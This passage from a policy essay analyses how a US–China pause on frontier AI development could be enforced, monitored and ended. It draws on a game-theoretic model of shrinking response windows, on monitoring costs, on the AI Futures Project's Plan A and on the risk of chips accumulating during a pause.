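If one country breaks the agreement, the other's quickest response is to resume development, which it can do without anyone's permission. But that would bring back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The terms could allow smaller responses first, such as letting the country that kept to them train one larger model or keep more chips outside inspection, so that a minor breach does not end the agreement.

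Sanctions would have to start quickly to be useful. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any one of several governments restore United Nations sanctions within about a month, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025. An AI agreement could similarly restore chip restrictions automatically unless both countries agree to keep them lifted. China could retaliate by withholding rare earth metals, which many industries need. Punishing the United States would be even harder, because it controls much of the chip supply and most international trade uses its currency.

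Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Such sabotage is possible, as a computer worm showed around 2010 when it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, probably setting the programme back by some months. But a data centre can restart from saved copies of a model, and states cannot attack a covert site they have not found. Ordinary faults would also become more dangerous, because a government might mistake a failed cooling system for an attack.

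Military strikes can make a government more determined to continue. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and many historians think the attack led Iraq to start a larger, secret weapons programme. Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. A threat to bomb a weaker state's data centres is more believable, but the two largest AI powers would then be enforcing a rule that nobody could enforce against them.

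### Countries outside the agreement

The United States and China together have more than 80 per cent of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of what inspectors need to watch. They would still need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea from the first day, because companies in those countries dominate parts of the chip supply. Otherwise, factories outside the agreement could keep selling chips to anyone who wanted them.

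Other countries matter too, because a company that could not train a model at home might try to do it abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building very large data centres with American chips. The agreement could make inspection a condition of buying chips, much as the Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. That would work well for new chips while a few suppliers control production, but it would not cover chips already in place.

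Many governments would have good reasons to join. Most have no frontier developer to restrain, and 22 leaders have already called for control of frontier models. But they could object that two countries had stopped everyone else from catching up. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An agreement would appeal more to governments without a frontier developer if it gave every member access to approved models and a say in when the limits changed.

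### How long could the leader wait?

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a pause between a leader and a follower might last. The follower begins six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

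At first diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it each month and slows down as it gets closer. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original lead. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the relation is:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, catching up takes about twice as long as the follower's initial lag, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

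Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The six-month figure is plausible for China, since estimates of the lag in open-weight models range from about three to ten months. The 12-month figure is more speculative, because no leading developer has ever stopped long enough to test it.

On these assumptions, the United States could pause alone for up to a year before China caught up, and it could stay ahead for longer by slowing down instead of stopping. At full speed, the leader in the model uses half of its compute for research on new capabilities, but it would need only about 0.86 per cent to avoid being overtaken, although its lead would shrink. This supports Vagle's view that the United States has room to slow down. It also favours Amodei's pacing over a complete halt if China refuses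 to join.

### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries instead pause and keep their promise, neither country's models improve, so the capability gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed. A follower that began to cheat after a year would therefore be just as far behind as before, but could do its own research twice as fast.

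The leader's response window, the time it has to detect and answer a breach, therefore shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Inspectors do not have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival resumes development. If *p* is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth:

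1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

Cheating yields no more than the 2.5 from complying once *p*, the chance that inspectors catch it in time, reaches about 32 per cent. As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep *p* that high, and faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

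| Month of the pause | Response window | Slowest average detection time that still deters | Monitoring cost to each country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

Inspectors can deter cheating even if they take longer on average to detect it than the response window allows, because they sometimes detect it early, and a one-in-three chance of doing so within the window is enough. The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window is 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

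### What would make an agreement last longer?

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of control after a race | 2.9 |
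| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without changing what a country could gain by cheating. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Both countries then have more to lose from a breakdown and are willing to pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would have to check that the research was taking place, but they would already be in the laboratories.

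Halving the cost of monitoring could keep the agreement in place almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting, because even the initial 12-month window would be too short for monitoring at a price both countries would pay. Governments that want the option of a pause therefore have a strong reason to fund better inspection tools now.

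Gan's figures are also relevant to the dispute over second place. In the basic example, each country expects an equal share of control after a race, and an agreement preserves those shares. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to break it, so cooperation ends after less than three months. If the leader expects 45 per cent, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. A concession by the United States could therefore lengthen the pause as well as persuade China to join.

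A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in only 4.4 months. China has far less compute than that, which is an advantage of making an agreement soon. Halving diffusion would add about three months to the 12-month response window, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add only a month and a half. Stopping leaks and theft may therefore be at least as valuable as withholding chips.

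### How much to trust the dates

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigned to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. Small changes to the inputs can matter a great deal, as the table shows. The finding that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate holds for many different inputs, so it is more useful than the result that a pause would fail in its nineteenth month.

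The model's least certain assumption may be that a country loses something important as soon as its rival catches up. In Gan's own example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule. The follower therefore has a strong reason to cheat only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps for cyberattacks or military planning.

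How long the country behind has to respond also matters, since the leader might cheat. Gan mostly assumes that the follower would always have 12 months. If that time shrinks too, and 12 months of progress at full speed would be enough for a decisive lead, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4. China would have good reason to worry about this, because the United States has far more chips to cheat with.

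Greater fear of AI does not always help the agreement. Gan also models the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's example, where a race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter a follower that knew this from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

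Deterring a rational government takes less monitoring than making the world safe. With just enough inspection to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than the governments in the example would pay for. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which would be a further drawback of monitoring for both sides.

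### Plan A's long agreement

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would need an agreement to last much longer. In its scenario, companies develop AI slowly after a deal in 2029 until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. The project calls this "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and the plan succeeds only just in time in the scenario.

Plan A addresses the problem of second place by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Because AI research would be public, China and other countries would have less reason to think the agreement was meant to keep them behind. But this would also narrow the gap between rivals, and in Gan's model, agreements between near equals are the hardest to keep because neither side has much time to respond to cheating. Plan A may therefore be easier to join than a freeze but harder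 to police. A five-year pause is also more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's basic example, though that example begins with less capable AI.

The plan estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades in some significant way within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7 per cent a year, and the chance of this happening between 2029 and 2040, when the agreement is due to end, would be about 53 per cent.

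One of them puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or forces the others to abandon it, at about 20 per cent, although the team expects such a project to divert only about half a per cent of the world's compute. The same author considers a breakdown of the agreement the larger and more neglected danger, more than twice as likely as a covert project succeeding in either way and only slightly less bad in its consequences. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that planners should put as much effort into preparing for an agreement's failure as into catching cheats.

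The estimates do not count decisively against Plan A. A slowdown that failed after eight years would still have helped if the countries used that time well for safety research and did not restart in a more dangerous position.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A restart could be more dangerous than the original race if chips had accumulated during the moratorium. If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, developers would have about 16 times as much after three years and 100 times as much after five. A training run that takes 90 days today would then take less than a day. On Gan's assumption about research speed, AI research would restart about ten times as fast, leaving very little time to notice and fix a problem.

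Some supporters of Plan A therefore think a badly designed pause could be worse than none. A pause that came too early might use up the public's patience and the leader's advantage while models were still too weak to teach researchers much. If it then collapsed, developers would race with far more chips and no better safeguards. Amodei raised a similar objection to a pause in 2023, but Plan A draws a different conclusion.

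The author who gives this warning still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing. He guesses that the chance of a great future would be 95 per cent with a well-run version of Plan A, 50 per cent with a ten-year slowdown that used only strict compute limits, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. The exact figures mean little, but on his estimates the quality of a slowdown matters more than whether there is one.

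The most obvious way to prevent a rush after a pause is to limit chip production and new data centres as well as training. This would keep the response window from shrinking so quickly and leave inspectors fewer chips to check. Plan A nevertheless calls for more compute during an agreement. Safer methods may be less efficient, so companies would need extra chips to get the same capability. For example, a company might have to give up a method that makes a model's reasoning more efficient but impossible for people to read. Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, so progress that comes from more compute is less likely to leak to a covert project.

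To make this safer, the plan would place new American data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, close to the United States. If the agreement broke down, each country would struggle to defend its own data centres, so it would destroy them before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on a smaller, agreed stock of chips at home. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

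The idea directly addresses the danger of a rapid restart, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting it. Each would put enormously expensive equipment where its rival could reach it, and Mongolia and Canada would have to accept the risk of becoming targets. In a crisis, one side might try to seize the chips before anyone could destroy them. Limiting new chips would be less attractive to the AI industry but much simpler for governments.

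### Conditions for ending a pause

The DNA pause of 1974 ended when scientists agreed on containment rules for the experiments they had put off. AI developers would need something similar, such as tests and safeguards that experts from both countries trusted. Biologists could study the danger in weakened bacteria, but nobody knows how to prove that a model more capable than any existing one will be safe. A treaty that required proof might never end, so it would have to require strong evidence at each stage instead.

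The governments should also settle in advance who can end the pause. If both have to agree, either can keep the other waiting indefinitely, and a country that feels trapped may cheat. But an agreement that either can leave at once offers little protection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and an AI treaty could do the same, with inspectors staying in the data centres during the notice period. Both countries could then restart at the same time, so neither would gain a head start by leaving.

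A fixed end date would make cheating less attractive near the end, as Gan's example shows, because a cheat would have too little time to catch up. But it might also allow unrestricted development to resume before anyone was ready. A sensible compromise would be a pause of about a year that both countries could renew, with faster detection required at each renewal as the time to respond to cheating shrank. But either country could demand new concessions each time.

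Development should restart in stages. If developers had 100 times as many chips after a five-year pause, the treaty could double the limit on training every three months instead of lifting it. The limit would take about 20 months to rise a hundredfold, and evaluators could test the new models at each step. Both governments would have to let inspectors stop the increases if the tests went badly, just when companies were most impatient to use their chips.
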